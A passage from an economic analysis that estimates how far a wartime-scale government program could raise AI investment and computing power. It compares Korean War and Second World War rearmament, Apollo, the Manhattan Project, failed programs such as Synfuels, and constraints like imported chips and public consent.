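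Starting from a baseline of 1.2% instead of 2.5% roughly doubles the wartime multiples because it excludes everything that businesses would have bought without the boom. That probably excludes too much, since some of the servers bought before 2024 already ran AI and a government in a hurry could reassign others. The 2.5% baseline includes too much because it also counts purchases that had nothing to do with AI. The right multiple for a Korea-sized program is therefore between 4.6 and 8.4, but the 2.5% baseline is easier to check and doesn't require guessing which computers count as AI.

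The calculation also assumes that companies would not respond by investing less. If the government paid for data centers that companies already planned to build, total investment would rise by less than government spending, or not at all.

### How this compares with private growth

Forecasts of company spending are in dollars, not shares of GDP. If spending started at 2.5% of GDP and GDP grew 6.2% a year, dollar spending would grow 76% a year in a ramp the size of the Korean War's and 116% a year in one the size of the Second World War's.

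Cloud companies' capital expenditure is already growing about that fast. The nine companies TrendForce tracks will increase theirs by 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) estimated 65% growth in 2025 for a group of eight companies. Compounded, the three rates give about 5.4-fold growth between 2024 and 2027, close to the 5.5-fold dollar growth of a Korea-sized ramp over three years.

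The forecast for 2027 could easily be too low. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 growth from 40% in November 2025 to 79% by May, in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), and to about 90% by early August.

Companies can match a wartime growth rate in spending because they started from a small base. The AI boom has added about 1.2 percentage points of GDP to American investment since 2024, while Korean War rearmament added 8.9 points in three years. To sustain that rate, companies would have to find far more money each year.

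An example shows how quickly the two could diverge. Suppose that American investment grows by 60% in 2027, like the nine companies' spending, and that growth then falls to 30%, 15% and 10%. The later rates are invented. In billions of dollars a year:

| Year | Private investment with slowing growth | Korea-sized ramp | Ramp on the scale of the Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 840 | 840 | 840 |
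| 2027 | 1,340 | 1,480 | 1,820 |
| 2028 | 1,750 | 2,600 | 3,930 |
| 2029 | 2,010 | 4,590 | 8,510 |
| 2030 | 2,210 | – | 18,420 |

After a year the Korea-sized ramp is only 10% ahead of private investment. By 2029 it is more than twice as high.

There are good reasons to expect private growth to slow. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital expenditure at five large companies to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. At the four companies Fitzgerald follows, free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) projects that free cash flow will be negative across the six largest cloud companies in both 2026 and 2027, with debt, leases and guarantees supporting more of the expansion. Amazon told investors in October that it could fund its plans and would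 spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. But lenders will eventually want to see profits, whereas a government can tax and keep paying for a program it considers vital even if the program never earns money.

The real surges were more abrupt than the smooth growth in this example. American defense spending rose by 9.2 percentage points of GDP in 1941. Adding that much to AI investment would multiply it by 4.7 in a single year, far more than companies have managed. The Korean buildup began more gradually. Matching it would roughly double AI investment in each of the first two years, then increase it by less than a tenth in the third. So wartime growth resembles the present pace of AI investment only on average. Chip and memory makers could not supply the immediate jump needed to match 1941.

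### From budgets to computing power

The amount of computing power this money would buy depends on prices. Berg and Ho assumed that chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year. If a surge did not raise prices, the computing power bought each year would grow by the dollar multiple times this improvement. The table also shows the results if prices rise, applying the elasticity formula to the whole increase in spending. Every figure compares annual purchases at the peak with annual purchases now.

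| Assumption | Korea-sized, after 3 years | Second World War-sized, after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in dollar spending | 5.5× | 22× |
| Computing power, chips improve and prices do not react | 12× | 63× |
| Computing power, supply elasticity of 2 | 6.8× | 22× |
| Computing power, supply elasticity of 1 | 5.1× | 13× |
| Computing power, supply elasticity of 0.5 | 3.9× | 8× |

The 12-fold and 63-fold results are upper bounds because they assume suppliers could meet any order at the usual price, which is clearly untrue of memory in 2026. The lower rows are rough, but an elasticity of 1 or less seems more likely for a program that has only three or four years.

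Even the upper bounds are less impressive next to the current trend. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If chips improve by 30% a year, spending has to double every year to keep up that pace. Spending that grew as fast as it did in the Korean War, by 76% a year, would fall slightly short, while growth at the Second World War rate would be slightly more than enough. For the first few years, a wartime budget would therefore do more to prolong the current growth in computing power than to speed it up. That could still make a large difference if private money were running out.

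Even the recent surge in private spending has lost much of its buying power to higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put memory at 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and forecast that their total spending would grow by 98%. Gartner (2026) expected DRAM prices to rise by 125% that year. If the price of all the memory the companies bought rose by that much, their spending would have grown by about 46% at 2025 prices. With TrendForce's estimate of a 270% rise for server DRAM, it would have grown by about 30%. TrendForce may be overstating memory's share, and neither calculation accounts for improvements in chips.

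At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, a Manhattan-sized addition would pay for 3.4 gigawatts of AI data centers a year and a Korea-sized one for 73. An addition on the scale of the Second World War would pay for about 330 gigawatts a year, more than twice the capacity of all the world's data centers today. Nobody could build data centers that fast, so the 17-fold multiple is useful only as an upper bound on spending.

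### How large the spending overhang is

Total American AI investment has almost no overhang left by the standard of the small precedents. A government program as large as the Manhattan Project would add much less than companies expect to add in 2027. It would still be nearly twenty times the government's present AI spending, and it could matter a great deal if the money went to a single developer or to work that companies neglect.

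Korean War rearmament, excluding the war itself, is the better guide for peacetime. It implies an overhang of about $1.5 trillion a year, and spending that much more would nearly triple current investment. Including the war raises the figure to $3 trillion. Reaching the level of the Second World War would take roughly another $10 trillion, but that money would be available only in a struggle for national survival, and most of it could not quickly be turned into computing power.

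"Quickly" matters in the definition. The Korean buildup raised spending by 2.3 percentage points of GDP in its first year, equivalent to about $770 billion today. TrendForce already expects the nine companies it tracks to spend about $570 billion more in 2027 than in 2026. A state AI buildup on the Korean scale would draw on the same chips and memory as those companies, so the overhang in computing power is much smaller than the overhang in money.

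The multiples are larger in China because private AI investment is lower, at 0.5% of GDP. Adding spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would nearly double the total, and adding spending on the scale of the Korean War would multiply it by about 19. The true multiples are probably lower, since the 0.5% covers only four companies and leaves out state-owned ones. China also has less access to the most advanced chips, so the extra money would be harder to use.

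The American overhang shrinks as companies invest more in AI. If private AI investment reached 4% of GDP before the government acted, a program on the scale of the Korean War would multiply total AI spending by 3.2 instead of 4.6, and one on the scale of the Second World War would multiply it by 11 instead of 17.

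## Where the comparison with AI fails

The estimated overhang of $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year is based on comparing AI to rearmament. AI differs from the earlier programs in who pays, who uses the result, where the equipment comes from and what the public would accept. Most of these differences make the historical benchmarks too high, but the prospect of revenue could make them much too low.

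### Forgotten programs

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked. A forecaster estimating what governments usually spend on an urgent technical problem should also count the programs that disappointed.

After the oil embargo of 1973, the United States greatly expanded federal energy research. From 1975 to 1980 it spent an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average, according to Stine. But the economy had grown, and energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the peak share for the Manhattan Project and for Apollo.

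Congress also tried to create a new industry in 1980 by setting up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help finance plants that would turn coal and oil shale into gas and liquid fuel. According to Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, Congress allotted the program $88 billion, most of it for later years. That was about 3% of GDP in 1980. Congress wanted at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Nobody had yet built such a plant, and meeting the target would have taken ten, at about $4 billion each.

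At the start of 1983, only two large plants were under construction, with a combined capacity of 32,000 barrels a day, according to Resources' *Synfuels*. Oil prices had begun to fall, and companies were abandoning their projects. The Congressional Research Service (1983) reported that the corporation had $14.9 billion available and that the Reagan administration did not intend to provide more. The corporation closed in April 1986. It had relied heavily on price guarantees, which cost the government nothing unless a plant produced fuel, so the $88 billion does not show how much the program spent.

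The Strategic Computing Initiative is the closest precedent in subject matter. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together and combine them into machines that could see, speak and reason. The program cost $1 billion, or about 0.002% of GDP a year. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) reports that its work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded its goals. Machine vision and general-purpose expert systems (software that applies specialists' rules) fell well short of theirs, and DARPA canceled the self-driving vehicle that depended on them. Managers tried at least eight ways of coordinating the work. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were premature, in which case a larger budget might have achieved little more.

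DARPA let the program end without a public assessment. It had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a new office director withdrew support because he thought a favorable account would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one. Other agencies have the same incentive not to publicize disappointing programs, so the list of well-known precedents probably leaves out many small and unsuccessful ones.

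Levin and Maas reply to this objection that even if nine out of ten crash programs for AGI were premature, the possibility that one would succeed makes them worth taking seriously. That is a good reason to study such programs, but it does not make 0.4% of GDP a likely budget for one. A better reply is that selection hardly affects the wartime shares, because the record includes spending by Germany, Japan and Italy, which lost, as well as by the winners. Selection does make the benchmark too high for a single peacetime project.

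### Goals and customers

Stine's explanation for the difference between energy research and the two famous programs is that they faced different threats, had different goals and served different customers. The last column of this table applies the same tests to AI:

| Test | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A German bomb | Soviet leadership in space | Mainly economic | Economic and military rivalry, mainly with China |
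| Goal | Build a bomb | Land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back | Diverse, affordable and cleaner energy | No agreed finish line |
| Customer | The government | The government | Private buyers | Mostly private buyers |

AI partly passes the threat test and does badly on the others. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) note that the government paid for all the research in the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that each program ended once it reached its technical objective. An AI program would have no such end point, so it might peak at a lower share of GDP than Apollo but last much longer.

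In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that Apollo is the better model. They expect a secret military program to destroy public trust in AI, as the association with nuclear weapons destroyed trust in nuclear power. They also think AI will be useful in so many fields that the country that applies it most widely will have the advantage, rather than the first to build a single powerful system. They add that a race to build data centers and power plants would favor China, which is very good at large construction projects.

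Their alternative would spread AI through schools and small businesses, pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, and support safety research, shared data and new power plants. It would also include diplomacy to keep the rivalry with China from escalating.

Chessen and Martell's case against secrecy is persuasive, but their plan has little in common with Apollo. Apollo had one goal and a deadline, and the government was its customer. A program with seven objectives and millions of private users looks much more like energy research, which never received more than 0.1% of GDP. Chessen and Martell also write that Manhattan and Apollo each took about 0.4% of GDP annually, but that was each program's share in its peak year. Apollo averaged about 0.2% over its whole life.

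Korean War rearmament is the best counterexample to Stine's tests. Its goal was general readiness rather than a single thing to build, yet defense spending rose by almost nine percentage points of GDP. A frightening enough threat can evidently make up for a vague goal. The tests are therefore more informative about a project the size of Apollo, where they suggest the benchmark could be too high by a factor of about four.

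### Public money in place of private money

No company was building an atomic bomb in 1942 or preparing to land on the Moon in 1961, so almost every federal dollar added to total spending on those projects. A government that spent heavily on AI now would often be buying chips that companies had already planned to buy. Congress has also been considering whether the government should own part of the industry, which the Congressional Research Service covers in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If the government bought shares from existing investors, it would own part of the existing data centers without adding any equipment.

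Research spending has often had the opposite effect. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% or 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or company. Their data covered industries in many rich countries and individual companies in France. Because governments may give more money to industries that are already growing, they used predicted changes in defense research to isolate the effect of the funding. The think tank CSIS makes a similar case for AI in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, arguing that public research produces early ideas for companies to build on.

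This evidence only weakly supports a crash program to build data centers, because many companies can use a new idea at once, while only one buyer can have a given chip. A program the size of the Manhattan Project would also increase federal AI spending about twentyfold, and an estimate based on ordinary budget changes is a poor guide to the effects of such a large increase.

AI investment is already displacing other spending. *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (Axios, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists put AI investment at about $600 billion in 2026. They found that it was reducing construction and other technology investment, and raising companies' borrowing costs, though they thought the effect was smaller than many people would expect. The effect would probably be larger if a government spent hundreds of billions of dollars more on AI.

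The next table shows total AI investment as a share of GDP after a surge, assuming private investment starts at 2.5% of GDP. In the middle column, each government dollar displaces 50 cents of private investment until no private investment is left.

| Government addition (points of GDP) | No displacement | Half displaced | Fully displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (0.42) | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
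| Korean rearmament without the war (4.5) | 7.0% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Korean rearmament, total (8.9) | 11.4% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Second World War (40.6) | 43.1% | 40.6% | 40.6% |

Displacement of private spending could cancel out a small program completely. It matters much less for a very large program, because it cannot remove more than the 2.5 points that companies now spend. A government could also limit displacement by paying for things companies neglect, such as safety research or chip plants that would otherwise not open.

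### Revenue

AI has paying customers, so lenders and shareholders may finance more spending than any legislature would approve in peacetime. If AI can do a large part of the work people are now paid for, investors could reasonably invest well over the 4% of GDP a year that British railways attracted in the 1840s, and the peacetime benchmarks would be too low.

Once investment levels off, data centers have to earn at least enough, after running costs, to pay for their replacements. That would take roughly $840 billion a year at today's investment level of 2.5% of GDP, and roughly $3.8 trillion at 11.4%, the level after a surge the size of the Korean War buildup. American employers spend roughly half of national income on pay and benefits, and $3.8 trillion is almost a quarter of that spending. Foreign customers would cover some of it, but AI would still have to replace or add an enormous amount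 of paid work.

The economic data did not yet show a change on that scale in mid-2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, compared industries by how exposed they are to AI. Productivity was growing faster in the most exposed industries, but the trends had not changed much over time. This is only weak evidence against large returns. As Soto and colleagues point out, the gains from earlier technologies of this kind came years after the investment, and most companies that use AI still use it lightly.

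The synthetic fuels program shows the risk of relying on revenue. Companies joined because they expected oil to be expensive, and they left when the price fell. The government had guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for the Great Plains gas plant in North Dakota, and it took over the plant after the private sponsors defaulted. Revenue can raise AI investment above what any peacetime government has spent on a project, but one wrong price forecast can end that investment.

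### Imported chips

In 1942 the United States could turn car factories into aircraft factories and hire workers left idle by the Depression. It has no comparable way of making AI chips today. About 90% of US high-technology equipment comes from abroad, mostly from East Asia, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026). The imported share is lower for the AI boom as a whole, because American builders put up the data centers.

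Importing makes a surge easier in one respect, because the country does not have to take the resources from its own households. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points to American growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Foreign factories supplied most of the increase, whereas in 1942 other American production had to shrink.

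But GDP is a poor guide to how much equipment those foreign factories can supply. Taiwan has roughly 90% of the world market for AI servers, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Moving Strongly into an Uncertain 2026* (2025). Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of Nvidia's chips, as Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* notes. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, so a Korea-sized program of $3 trillion a year would need about $2 trillion of it, around twice Taiwan's GDP. Some of that money would go to American chip designers and Korean memory makers, but the order would still far exceed what Taiwan could fill in three years. Its economy may already grow by as much as 10% in 2026.

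The share of the world's advanced chip production that a government secures would be a better measure than the share of GDP it spends. A government that secured half of that production would have the same computing power whether it cost 3% or 10% of GDP. The US government could order Nvidia to serve federal customers first, but it has no such authority over a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. Italy had a similar problem in the Second World War, when the Allies cut off its imports.

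Stockpiling chips and building plants at home would help, but new plants take three or four years. So even if the benchmark is right about dollars, it greatly overestimates how much computing power a state could add in the time wartime spending took to ramp up.

### Equipment that soon needs replacing

The Manhattan Project's plants could keep making bomb material after the war, while AI equipment becomes outdated much faster. Each new generation of chips is more powerful and does the same work for less money, but as Fiori and colleagues explain, only buyers who keep investing in new equipment benefit.

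Suppose that a surge leaves a government with $3 trillion of computing equipment that lasts five years. Replacing a fifth of it each year would cost $600 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, for as long as the government wanted to keep equipment worth that much. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, then five years later the government could maintain its original computing power for about $160 billion a year. But a rival that kept spending $600 billion would by then be adding 3.7 times as much computing power each year. Chip prices may not keep falling at that rate. Fiori and colleagues found that import prices for computers and semiconductors have recently been rising after decades of decline.

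Because computing hardware has a short life, a country cannot build up its computing power in one expensive burst and then stop paying, as the United States did after Apollo. This does not make the peak share too high or too low. States have kept up larger commitments, as the United States did after the Korean War, and jets and missiles also went out of date.

### Public consent

The American public supported the Second World War, whose budget funded the atomic bomb, though it never voted on the bomb itself. Stine also attributes support for Apollo to a public that felt threatened by Soviet successes in space. An AI program the size of the Manhattan Project would take about 2% of today's federal budget, close to Apollo's share at its peak, and Congress could approve it without asking people to give up much. A program the size of the Korean War effort would require large tax increases, spending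 cuts or borrowing, and one on the scale of the Second World War would require rationing.

Economic threats have not produced that kind of support. In April 1977 President Carter called the effort to solve the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war" and said that only preventing war was a greater challenge. Households could see the problem in the price of gasoline, yet spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP. Japan's announcement of an ambitious AI program alarmed many members of Congress, but Strategic Computing, the American response, cost a tiny fraction of GDP.

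Support for an AI race may be weak from the start. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) argues that most people do not want one. The institute is an advocacy group that opposes federal favors for the industry, so its claim is not neutral evidence of public opinion. Still, many voters may see AI itself as the danger, a political problem that did not arise with tanks in 1942.

Several events could change their minds:

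- A rival might demonstrate a clearly superior AI system. The nearest precedent is Gagarin's flight, which raised NASA's spending by about 0.6 points of GDP.
- An AI-enabled attack that killed many Americans could have an effect more like Pearl Harbor's, especially if the government could quickly show who was responsible. Cyberattacks are often hard to attribute, and an enemy that nobody can identify is a poor basis for wartime taxes.
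- A war between major powers could raise AI spending as part of a general military buildup, as the Korean War did for nuclear weapons production.
- A disaster caused by an American company's AI might have the opposite effect and lead voters to demand limits on development.

None of these events has a direct precedent, and the same event could lead one country to spend more on AI and another to regulate it. Without a shock that voters see as a matter of survival, wartime spending shares are much too high a benchmark for AI.

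### Which objections matter most

This ranking starts from the Korean buildup of 8.9 percentage points of GDP. The sizes are rough judgments based on the cases above.

| Rank | Objection | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public consent | Lowers it from 8.9 points to less than 1 without a war or similar shock |
| 2 | Imported chips | Leaves the dollars unchanged but cuts the computing power they buy by more than half |
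| 3 | Revenue | Could raise private spending by several points |
| 4 | Displacement of private money | Lowers total investment by up to 2.5 points |
| 5 | Goals and customers | Lowers a single peacetime project from 0.4% of GDP to perhaps 0.1% |
| 6 | Selection | Points the same way as goals and customers, and rests partly on the same energy case |
| 7 | Short asset life | Leaves the peak unchanged but raises the cost of staying there |

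Revenue is the hardest difference to rank. It would become the most important if AI revenue grew to a large fraction of what employers now pay people, because companies could then invest at wartime levels without any public sacrifice.

A war over Taiwan is one of the few events that might persuade Americans to pay for AI on a wartime scale, but it could also cut off most of the chips they would want to buy.
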